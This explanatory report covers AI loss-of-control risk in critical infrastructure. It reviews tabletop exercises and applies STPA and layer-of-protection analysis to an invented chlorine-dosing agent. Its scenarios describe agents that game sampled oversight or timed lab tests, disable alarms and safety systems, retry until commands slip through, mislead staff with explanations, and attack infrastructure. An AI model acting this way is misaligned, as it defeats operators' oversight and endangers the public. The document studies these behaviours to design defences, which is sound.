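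Planners are familiar with regional blackouts, but AI changes them in two ways. Pendleton and colleagues note that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since AI needs power, water, data centres and telecommunications. A restart plan that relies on an AI tool may therefore fail along with the grid. Thapa and colleagues add that shared models and automated decisions can spread a failure between organisations that share no pipes or cables, so a map of physical connections will miss some of the routes.

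The most extreme response in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* is to deliberately shut down power and production to stop a hostile AI system, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. The paper also describes AI agents that compete for energy or money faster than people can intervene. Both scenarios remain hypothetical, and the sequence of failures in the region is inferred.

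### What the published exercises tested

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the most detailed public exercise on AI agents that attack infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions held over two months from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

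In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide, and are taking over factories.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, the players wanted China's help to lock down networks. Because they could not do both, they looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

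In every session the players also wanted to shut down selected equipment and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack. They doubted that the government could do it, and did not know which systems to choose. Lacking a better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In a real emergency, an official who knows little about an operator's plant may therefore ask the operator to disconnect systems. The operator should already know what it can disconnect, for how long, and who would be harmed.

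The exercise cannot show that agents could carry out such an attack, because the attack was a premise of the script. Its findings reflect what the players wanted, given two hours and no preparation. RAND says players came from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence agencies, but it mentions no power or water company.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a looser simulation, held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Players represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. The institute concluded that current crisis plans may not suit events that are so fast and unclear. One player, Peter Huang, found "no plan,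 no manual" and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every case. The institute does not say how many people took part or compare the teams' decisions, so the simulation is weak evidence about how people would respond.

European governments have since tried RAND's format. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. These exercises all focus on decisions by national governments, so an operator has to run its own to find out how a night shift would cope.

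RAND's other main contribution is a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. It found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Its recommendations are mainly for governments and AI developers. The missing threshold is the most useful finding for an operator's scenarios, because it means that no plan should depend on a government declaring an emergency at a particular moment.

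### Choosing without probabilities

Risk managers often rank dangers by multiplying likelihood by damage, but nobody has a defensible estimate of likelihood for these five scenarios. Wasil and colleagues argue that a plausible threat to national security deserves preparation even when experts disagree about it. That is a reasonable rule for deciding which scenarios to consider, but almost any well-described scenario meets it, and an operator with a limited budget also needs a way to rank them.

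The obvious way to start comparing scenarios is by their consequences. An operator can estimate how many people would lose the service, for how long, and how many of them depend on it to stay alive. It should count only harm that it could prevent or reduce. Otherwise human extinction would top every operator's list, and a water utility would learn nothing from the ranking about its own valves.

Time to harm matters as much. Thapa and colleagues make the delay between detecting a failure and containing it one of their five criteria for judging AI in infrastructure. In a scenario, people can be the safeguard only if

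time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm.

Suppose the waterworks notices the closed valve after 20 minutes, takes 15 to decide what to do, and needs an hour to get a crew there. The crew would arrive after 95 minutes, well before the hospital's four-hour tank ran out. A dialysis clinic on the same main with no tank would lose water before the shift noticed the closed valve. For the clinic, the operator needs a safeguard that works in advance or automatically. The loss of staff skills is also a fast scenario, even though skills decay over years, because staff have only a few minutes to act when they need them.

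The third test is whether one safeguard serves several scenarios, which is the players' no-regret idea on a smaller scale. The table gives an inferred judgement on this for four safeguards. Fallback operation means running the service without the AI system, by hand or with simple automation, perhaps at reduced quality.

| Safeguard | Own agent exceeds task | Outside agent enters | Shared supplier fails | Skills are lost | Regional failure |
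|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised fallback operation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits built into the controllers | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Ability to cut outside connections | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Communications independent of the public network | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Fallback operation helps in every scenario, so most operators should begin with the one that tests it most directly, the failure of a shared supplier. That scenario also requires the fewest assumptions about AI, since suppliers also fail for ordinary reasons. An operator whose agents can already move equipment should treat the first scenario as equally urgent. An operator that uses no AI should plan for the outside agent next, after checking that its suppliers' products contain no AI.

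A safeguard for one scenario can cause another. If the power distributor cuts its outside connections, it may lose the forecasts or vendor support it needs to supply power. The RAND players had the same worry about their emergency measures and asked for estimates of the side effects. Each scenario should therefore include the harm the response could do, and the formal hazard analysis that follows can check each safeguard for such harm.

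### Do vivid scenarios mislead planners?

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, argues in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011) that stories of total collapse draw money and attention to the least likely part of the problem and away from duller failures, such as worn-out equipment. Military theorists between the world wars expected bombing to paralyse industrial societies. When blackouts in New York in the 1930s caused little disorder, they replied that a deliberate attack would be different. But cities kept working when the bombing came. In August 2003, a two-day blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. New Yorkers did not panic, and some directed traffic.

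*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) extends the argument to AI. It responds to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), which reported that AI companies were rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe, probably a cyberattack. By Lawson's account, the companies expected it within 6 to 12 months. Lawson sees such exercises as partly marketing aimed at Congress, and objects that news coverage treats the exercises themselves as evidence of the threat. He notes that a RAND exercise from the 1990s imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks, but cyberattacks have been Iran's least effective response in the present war. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) similarly says that constantly escalating doomsday language distracts from risks that people can act on.

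Lawson is right that a script proves nothing, and this applies to the five scenarios above as much as to RAND's. But the historical evidence is mostly about what happens after infrastructure fails. In 2011 Lawson assumed, for the sake of argument, that a cyberattack could cause mass disruption, and disputed only that society would then fall apart. Operators have reason to plan even if society stays orderly, because hospital patients can still die in an outage. One report attributed as many as eleven deaths to the 2003 blackout.

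Operators could also overreact. Lawson points out that most wartime blackouts were self-imposed and usually did not stop the bombs. An operator that disconnects itself at the first rumour of a rogue agent could do its customers similar harm for as little benefit.

The remedy in Lawson's 2011 paper is resilience, which is useful whether or not the feared attack comes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, reaches a similar position from the opposite expectation, that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Operators can test a safeguard by asking whether they would still want it if the scenario did not involve AI. Spare pumps, trained staff and independent radios pass because they also help in a flood. Strict limits on what an AI agent may do fail this test, so the case for them has to rest on evidence about agents. The July attack provides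 some of that evidence, and it is a reason for operators to set those limits before they connect an agent to any equipment.

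## How does an operator get from a scenario to a list of safeguards?

A scenario describes one route to harm, but a plant with an AI agent has many. An operator needs to find the other routes and judge whether its safeguards would hold on each. Safety engineers have a method for each task. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a structured search for ways people or machines could control a system badly. Layer of protection analysis is a rough calculation of how often harm would get past the safeguards. Engineers developed both methods for plants without AI agents. STPA adapts to agents fairly well, but the estimates from layer of protection analysis can be badly wrong.

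An invented waterworks, with invented figures, can illustrate both. It takes water from a river, filters it, adds chlorine to kill germs, and sends it through a storage tank to the town. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and far too much makes the water harmful to drink. An AI agent adjusts the dose day and night, with instructions to keep the chlorine within a set range and use as little as possible. One person is on shift.

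### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA starts from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps.

In step one, the team decides what it wants to prevent. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. At the waterworks, the losses are that people fall ill and that the town runs out of water. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The waterworks has three:

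- Water with too little chlorine enters the supply.
- Water with too much chlorine enters the supply.
- The works cannot deliver enough water.

The handbook keeps causes out of this step because a team that names one too early tends to overlook the less obvious ones. The list therefore leaves out possible causes such as a broken chlorine sensor or an agent that ignores its instructions.

The team then restates each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "water entering the supply must contain a safe amount of chlorine". A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if over-chlorinated water leaves the works, staff must detect it and keep it from reaching customers. Shutting off the supply is the obvious way to do that, but it could cause the third hazard, so the team has to consider all three together.

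In step two, the team draws the control structure, a map of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. From top to bottom, the waterworks has these levels:

- Managers set the safe range for chlorine and decide what the agent may do. They receive monthly reports.
- The person on shift sets the agent's target, and can override the dose or switch the agent off. This person sees the control-room screen and gets a laboratory test of the water every morning.
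- The agent sends a dose to the dosing controller. It reads the water flow, the cloudiness of the river water and the chlorine level at the outlet.
- The dosing controller, a simple industrial computer, converts the dose into a pump speed and reads the same sensors.
- The pump injects the chlorine.

The vendor stands to one side of this chain and can update the agent remotely.

A line on the map shows that someone can send a command, but not that anyone will obey it, so the method suits AI agents well. Drawing the map can also reveal flaws before any further analysis, and here it reveals two. First, the agent, the controller and the control-room screen all depend on one chlorine analyser, so a false reading would mislead all of them until the next morning's test. Second, the vendor can change how the agent behaves without anyone at the works finding out.

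### Unsafe commands and their causes

In step three, the team looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular context. For example, raising the dose is right when a storm has muddied the river but dangerous on a quiet night. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when needed, it is given when harmful, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Leveson and Thomas say these four types can be proved to cover every case.

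The table applies them to the agent's one command, setting the dose. Each safeguard enforces the opposite of the unsafe action. The safeguards and tests are inferred, not taken from a water-industry standard.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not raise the dose when the river turns cloudy | The dosing controller raises the dose by a fixed rule, with or without the agent | Disconnect the agent, simulate cloudy water and check that the dose rises within five minutes |
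| Given when harmful | The agent sets a high dose while the flow is low at night | The controller refuses any dose above a limit tied to the flow | From the agent's own account, request a dose above the limit, then try to change the limit. Both attempts must fail and alert staff |
| Wrong time | The agent expects demand to drop and cuts the dose before the flow has fallen | The controller accepts a cut only after the flow meter confirms the drop | Hold the flow steady, request a cut and check that the controller refuses it |
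| Wrong duration | The agent leaves a temporary high dose running after it has disinfected a pipe | A timer in the controller ends every temporary dose after 30 minutes unless a person renews it | Start a temporary dose, cut the agent's connection and check that the dose returns to normal on time |

All four safeguards are in the dosing controller, because an agent that ignores its instructions would also ignore a limit written there.

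The handbook advises teams not to cross out an unsafe action just because the plant already has a safeguard against it. Its reasons are that the safeguard may not work in the worst case and that nobody would deliberately design a controller that relied on it. The team should record the unsafe action first and then judge whether the existing safeguard is good enough.

Step four is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. The agent could set a high dose on a quiet night for several reasons. Dirt could make the analyser read low, so the agent tries to correct a shortage that does not exist. Staff might have told the agent to prevent low-chlorine alarms above all else. The vendor might have replaced the underlying model that evening. For security, the handbook adds the question of how an adversary could create each cause, for instance by faking the analyser's signal.

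The limit in the dosing controller protects against all of these causes. But the team must also consider hazards that arise without an unsafe command. If the agent sends the right dose but the pump jams at full speed, the limit doesn't help. The waterworks therefore needs a safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system that brings a process to a safe state when it reaches a dangerous condition. In this case, the system has its own analyser and closes the outlet valve if the chlorine level is too high or too low.

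### What researchers found when they applied STPA to AI

The team must also analyse the commands that the person on shift can give, including the command to switch off the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why such a command might come too late, never come or have no effect. (STAMP is the theory of accidents on which STPA is based.) According to its table, people may know that they should stop an AI system but hold back because the service depends on it. They may have an outdated idea of what it can do. The system may act faster than they can, or give them misleading information.

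They tried the table on one hypothetical case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in private chats. Supervisors check a sample of both flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario they found, the agent can predict which chats the supervisors will sample, so it could behave well on those and differently on the rest. In another, the agent correctly disregards a badly chosen instruction, and a supervisor who forces it to comply makes a missed threat more likely.

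The waterworks has much the same sampling problem. The laboratory tests the water every morning, so an agent that knew the schedule could bring the chlorine back into range just before the test. An operator can prevent this cheaply by taking some samples at times the agent cannot learn.

Barrett and colleagues found the table easy to use, and many of its rows fitted the case. This is modest evidence, since they wrote both the table and the case and did not compare their approach with other methods. An earlier study by Simon Mylius, which they cite, found that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured analysis misses. The table by Barrett and colleagues covers only people supervising a system that contains AI. It leaves out AI that acts as an automatic controller, groups of agents, and outside interference, so it helps an operator analyse how the person on shift supervises the agent, but not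 how the agent controls the pump.

They also point out that the analysis may show nobody could control the proposed system effectively, in which case the designers should not build it. STPA can therefore legitimately lead an operator to leave the agent unconnected.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement closer to the dosing agent, in which the AI system both receives and gives commands. It models a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. The developer is a composite based on companies' public documents, legislation and some assumptions. The paper applies three methods to this case.

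The first was System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, in which analysts read the official description of a system and look for missing controls. Four important tasks, including pausing or restricting the model and reporting incidents, had no named person or team in charge. One named role could deploy a model before its audit was complete, but none could cut back its use.

They then applied STPA, using a formal procedure from *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025). Thomas designed the procedure partly to help beginners and make gaps easier to see. For each command, the analyst considers a wrong decision based on good information, a wrong decision based on bad information, a correct command that nobody carries out, and a correct command that is carried out but does not have the expected effect. The most relevant finding for infrastructure is that the safety team could shut the agent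 down correctly but too late, because approval was slow or the warning was delayed. In the model, a person reviewed an agent's work about 30 minutes after the agent finished it. At the waterworks, that delay could let half an hour of badly dosed water into the storage tank.

The third was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts look at how small, normal variations in daily work can combine. It showed how several safeguards could weaken together without anything breaking. Staff under pressure to work faster grant more exceptions, delete alarms that have never caught anything and review each change less carefully. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin of safety. A model upgrade can have a similar effect immediately, because the monitoring was tuned to the old model.

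These results lead to three additions to the waterworks' list. Every safeguard needs a named owner. The person on shift needs written authority to switch off the agent without waiting for approval. Staff should also repeat all four tests whenever the vendor changes the model, so the vendor has to tell them about each change.

Carlucci and colleagues show only that such problems could exist, because they had no operational data and a company may have people in charge whom it does not mention in public. They also note that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. An operator could reduce this problem by having a control-room worker and a security specialist each draw the control structure, then comparing the two versions.

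A full analysis also takes a lot of work. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to write about 250 causal scenarios for a simple control structure, and a second instance to sort them into a usable number of groups. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main constraint on STPA and examines what can go wrong when a language model does the analysis. For example, someone could tamper with the description of the plant to steer the results, or the tool could fail to log one of its requests to the model. If a small water company uses such a tool to save work, its engineers should check the scenarios themselves, and the agent that doses the chlorine should have no part in the analysis.

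### How layer of protection analysis works

STPA produces a list of safeguards but does not show whether they are enough. For that, process engineers often use layer of protection analysis. A protection layer is a safeguard that can by itself stop a hazardous chain of events, if it is independent of the cause and of the other layers. The engineer estimates how often the chain begins and how likely each layer is to fail when needed, and multiplies the figures, as GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a software manual, explains:

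harmful events per year = dangerous commands per year × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails

Suppose that once in ten years the agent sends a dangerously high dose that gets past the limits in the dosing controller. An alarm then sounds in the control room, and the person on shift should stop the pump. This fails one time in ten. If it does, the safety instrumented system should close the outlet valve, and this fails one time in a hundred. The result is

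0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 harmful events per year,

or one in 10,000 years.

That figure means one waterworks has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful event in any given year. A thousand similar waterworks would together have a harmful event about every ten years. A common-cause failure, such as a bad update to a model they all used, could hit many of them at once.

The one-in-ten figure for the alarm is a common assumption. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives it as the typical chance that a person fails to act correctly in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might improve the figure to one in a hundred. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis*, the whole calculation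 gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate of risk.

Independence is the assumption that most often causes trouble, even without AI. After petrol overflowed from a tank and exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the regulator asked its laboratory to examine how companies were using the method. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven analyses for fuel tanks in detail. Some were inconsistent in how they treated links between the cause of an overflow and the layers meant to stop it. Some broke the cause into several errors and assumed that these were independent, which could have made an overflow look unrealistically rare. Only one tested how much the result changed when an assumption was changed. The reviewers used the companies' documents and did not assess the sites, so they could not tell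 how safe the tanks were.

### When the agent can reach the safeguards

The waterworks agent's account may let it change the level at which the alarm sounds as well as set the dose, perhaps because the vendor wanted it to reduce false alarms. The alarm would then no longer be independent of the agent. The usual rule, according to the process safety consultancy Primatech, is that a safeguard gets no credit if it depends on whatever started the chain of events, so the alarm's chance of failure in the calculation becomes 1.

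| What the agent can alter | Calculation | One harmful event in |
|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| The alarm | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| The safety system | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 | 100 years |
| Both | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 10 years |

The expected rate of harm is a thousand times higher in the last row than in the first, even though the plant has the same equipment and nothing has broken in any of these cases.

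It may seem too pessimistic to assume that an agent will disable a safeguard whenever it can. Let *q* be the share of dangerous commands in which the agent has also disabled both layers. In the remaining cases the layers fail at random, with a combined chance of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Then

harmful events per year = 0.1 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.001).

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent has disabled both layers (*q* = 0.01), the result is about 0.0011 events a year, or one in roughly 900 years. That is about 11 times the frequency in the original calculation. Once *q* is well above one in a thousand, it largely determines the result, and making the safety system more reliable hardly helps.

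Nobody can supply a good value for *q*. Carlucci and colleagues considered modelling loss of control with probabilities but decided against it. They found no accepted way to break the problem into steps, no past catastrophes to count, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to act in ways that lead to loss of control.

A more serious problem is that the multiplication assumes failures are random and independent. A valve is no more likely to jam when the alarm has failed. But a capable agent may look for the one combination of settings that lets its command through, even if the engineers considered that combination too unlikely to matter. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July searched in this way, although their task was hacking.

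The calculation can fail simply because an agent keeps trying. If each dangerous command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing both layers, and the attempts are independent, an agent that sends about 700 such commands has an even chance of getting one through. The agents in July took far more actions than that. HSE advises that an automatic shutdown should not reset itself without good justification. This matters much more with an agent, because a shutdown that only a person can reset ends the series of attempts. Likewise, the agent should be disconnected if the dosing controller repeatedly rejects its commands.

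The agent can also weaken the alarm without touching its settings. A person who hears an alarm at night may ask the agent what is wrong, and the agent may reply that the analyser needs cleaning. In their study of the coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues warned that reading the agent's own explanation alongside its work could sway even careful reviewers. HSE already advises that every safety alarm should have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. At the waterworks, that response should be to stop the dosing pump before consulting the agent.

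Existing rules already cover much of this. HSE also says that safety alarms should be independent of the system that controls the process, and that automatic shutdowns should be sufficiently independent of it. Standards such as IEC 61508 govern how reliable a safety instrumented system must be. A careful engineer who knew that the agent could change the alarm level would not count the alarm as a safeguard. But it can be difficult to discover that the agent has this access, which may come through a shared password, an engineering laptop that can reprogram both the control and safety systems, or the vendor's remote connection.

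Before calculating, the operator should therefore list everything the agent can read, change or influence, including through people and other software. It should assign a failure probability of 1 to every layer on that list, and use the agent's own account to test the layers that appear to be out of reach. The result is still a best case, because it leaves out any route the team has missed. If that result is unacceptable, the operator should add another safeguard or reduce the agent's access.

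### Do physical limits restore independence?

Process engineers can reasonably reply that an agent, however clever, cannot push more chlorine through a pump than the pump can deliver, or open a valve that a steel pin holds shut. HSE favours simple technical measures over complex ones, and suggests using different kinds of technology, such as relief valves, so that a single cause does not disable every safeguard. Cyber-informed engineering, an approach to designing plants that can withstand digital attacks, relies on similar measures.

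At the waterworks, the pump's capacity protects the town only if it is too small to deliver a dangerous overdose of chlorine. On a quiet night, 50 litres of water pass through each second and each litre needs 1 milligram of chlorine, so the pump delivers 50 milligrams a second. On the worst day, the flow is 200 litres a second and the dirty water needs 3 milligrams per litre, or 600 milligrams a second. A pump big enough for the worst day could give the town 12 times the normal dose on a quiet night, so its capacity is far too high a limit to protect anyone.

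The operator could install two pumps. The agent controls a small one that delivers at most 150 milligrams a second, which is enough for an ordinary day. At night this pump could triple the normal dose, which we assume would be unpleasant but not dangerous. The second pump is a large one for storms and has no connection to the agent. If only a person can start the large pump, the operator loses the first safeguard in the table, because the controller can no longer raise the dose automatically when the river turns very cloudy. A switch wired directly to the large pump would solve this by starting it when the water reaches a set cloudiness.

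The small pump protects the town only while the agent controls nothing else that affects the concentration. If the agent can also reduce the flow of water to 12 litres a second, even the small pump will again give about 12 times the normal dose. Each machine would be running within its physical limits and only the combination would be dangerous, so a check of each machine's limits would miss the problem. STPA can find it because the team analyses commands in context.

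An agent may also influence the people who maintain physical safeguards. If it plans the maintenance, it could postpone the test of a relief valve or order a larger pump as a replacement. It could do either without bad intent. For example, an agent told to shorten the maintenance backlog might drop the test of a valve that has never failed. For a simple device whose faults show up only in tests, the average chance of failure rises roughly in proportion to the time between tests. A valve that would fail one time in 100 with yearly tests would fail about one time in 20 if staff tested it only every five years. Staff should therefore schedule these tests themselves and approve every change to the equipment.

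With those precautions, the reply largely holds for overdosing. In the worst case, the agent can disable both the alarm and the safety system. If the small pump's limit is also missing one time in a hundred, perhaps because someone has connected the large pump to the agent during repairs, the rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 harmful events a year, or one in 1,000 years. The plant lost a factor of 1,000 in protection, and the physical limit restores a factor of 100.

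Limiting the pump's size doesn't prevent underdosing, because it can't ensure that the agent adds enough chlorine. To prevent underdosing, the waterworks still depends on the dosing controller's fixed rules and on a safety system that the agent cannot reach. When that system closes the outlet valve, it protects the town from germs, but the storage tank starts to empty, and staff have only until it runs dry to dose the water safely without the agent.

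## Which existing risk management frameworks can operators build on, and what do they leave out?

The waterworks with the chlorine agent could build on what it already has. Its engineers probably follow a safety standard for the automatic outlet valve and a security standard for the control network, and its managers may have an AI policy. But no single standard yet covers all of AI risk assessment in operational technology, according to the American National Standards Institute's article *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*.

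The existing frameworks address different risks: equipment failure in safety engineering, attacks in security, and poor model performance in AI management. An AI agent that exceeds its task can look like any of these, so operators need to draw on all three fields. The frameworks are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

### Functional safety: protection separate from control

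Functional safety is the part of safety that comes from automatic systems that detect danger and act on it. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and makers of safety equipment certify their products against it. IEC 61511 adapts that standard for the owners of process plants (Lundteigen, 2026), so it is the closest fit for the waterworks. The IEC 61511 package now on sale is dated 2026, but its main part is still the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

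An operator who follows IEC 61511 first analyses the hazards and decides how much to reduce each risk. The operator assigns part of that reduction to the safety instrumented system, specifies what the system must do, builds and tests it, and keeps testing it for as long as the plant runs. If a safety function is out of service, the operator must put another measure in its place and monitor that measure.

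The size of the reduction determines the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that the plant rarely needs fails between one time in ten and one time in a hundred when called on. Each higher level divides both rates by ten, so a SIL 4 function fails between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000. The outlet valve at the waterworks is assumed to fail one time in a hundred, which puts it on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

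These standards also separate protection systems from control systems, because a fault in the control system may have caused the danger. According to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, an operator may count at most two protection layers inside the ordinary control system, and together they may be credited with reducing risk by a factor of no more than 100. The alarm at the waterworks is one such layer. An operator should count neither layer if the agent can alter the control system.

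Separation is the most valuable thing these standards offer for managing loss of control. The outlet valve at the waterworks will close if the water is over-chlorinated, whatever the cause, so this protection doesn't depend on the operator understanding the agent.

The reliability figures are less helpful. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but software has no comparable failure rate, because it fails whenever circumstances expose a mistake in its design. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that nobody can generally put a probability on such failures. A supplier that has met all the standard's requirements may still claim that a safety function meets its target. This is reasonable for a short program that engineers can inspect line by line, but the profession does not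 yet have the methods to support such a claim for a language model.

Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who compared OpenAI's test environment with nuclear plants, had earlier raised a related objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf criticised AI researchers for borrowing hardware methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can break. These methods do not reveal harm that comes from the design of the whole system. For example, they would miss the risk from an agent that raises an alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, because no part has broken.

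The standards also leave a gap between safety and security. The draft third edition requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, but IEC refers readers to security standards for most of the work that follows. An agent using its own valid account may not be malevolent, and its actions may pass the computers' authorisation checks. The operator can close this gap by listing the agent in the hazard analysis as a possible cause of every dangerous command it can send.

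Finally, functional safety standards are meant to bring a process to a safe state, which in a factory is usually a shutdown. Infrastructure operators often have no such state. Closing an outlet valve eventually leaves a town without water, and a hospital cannot shut down at all. The standards help operators stop a process safely but give them little help in keeping the service running.

### Can AI be part of a safety function?

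The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and barely deals with AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the standard's software part as advising against AI above safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and taking no position at SIL 1. This advice is not a ban, though some other safety standards forbid AI.

Part of the reason is that AI models can fail far more often than SILs allow. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, notes that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 per cent, whereas SIL 4 allows a failure about once in 100,000 years. To convert accuracy into a failure rate, suppose a model makes one decision a minute and gets 99 per cent right. It makes about 14 wrong decisions a day. If one wrong decision in a thousand is dangerous, the model fails dangerously about five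 times a year. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives more detailed guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by how close it comes to a safety function, as shown in this table, where the waterworks examples are inferred.

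| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | A model decides when to close the outlet valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model checks the safety system's analyser for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A model drafts the program that closes the valve |
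| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The agent's doses change how often the valve has to close |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it | A model forecasts next month's chlorine purchases |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. Deep learning models mostly belong in class II or III, and large language models are probably class III.

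The report offers no sufficient way to reduce the risk of class III technology at levels A to C, but existing safety methods are enough for any class at level D. An operator with a language-model agent therefore has a strong incentive to place it at level D, and can easily do so too quickly.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a careful design that shows the difficulty. Its AI tool supports the crews who fuel ships with hydrogen. If gas leaks, the tool estimates the leak rate, forecasts how the cloud will spread, and shows staff how uncertain the forecast is. A conventional system without AI shuts down the fuelling when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn. A fault in the AI therefore cannot prevent the shutdown, and the paper places the tool at level D.

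But the tool is meant to let staff act early enough to avoid a shutdown, and so to reduce how often the safety system has to act. TR 5469 gives a change in that frequency as its example of level C. An overly optimistic forecast could increase the frequency if it persuades staff to go on fuelling. The AI and the shutdown system also use the same sensors, so one bad sensor could give both a wrong reading. The design is still much safer than one in which the AI controls the shutdown, but the boundary between the two levels is less clear than the label suggests.

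By the same reasoning, the chlorine agent belongs at level C even if it cannot reach the safety system, because every dangerous dose forces the valve to act. The classification is only an example, so it does not forbid the agent. But the operator has no accepted method for making the agent itself safe enough, and must therefore build protection that works however the agent behaves. Level C also excludes models that keep learning in service, so the operator should use a fixed version and treat each update as a change to the plant.

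The report's most practical advice concerns the equipment around the model. A simple non-AI controller can take over when a monitor detects trouble. A supervisory function can keep the AI's commands within a safe range, as the dosing controller does at the waterworks. Several models, preferably trained by different teams on different data, can also check one another. Two products that run on the same developer's model would not provide this diversity.

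A fixed limit on each command is often not enough, because many plants respond slowly. Filling a reservoir at full rate is safe when it is half empty but not when it is almost full, since water already in the pipe keeps arriving after the pump stops. The limit must therefore depend on the state of the plant. If the limits are too tight, the AI does nothing that the limiter could not have done alone. Human supervision can also fail. The report describes a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too slow, not knowing that there is ice on the road.

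#### What the revisions will change

The third edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI directly. Under the 2025 draft of its first part, the standard applies to class I technology, and to class II technology together with additional requirements from a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It is unclear how the standard treats class III. The first part mentions it only in connection with the hardware that runs class III software. The scope of the software part, as reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, names class III but doesn't make clear whether or how the requirements apply to it.

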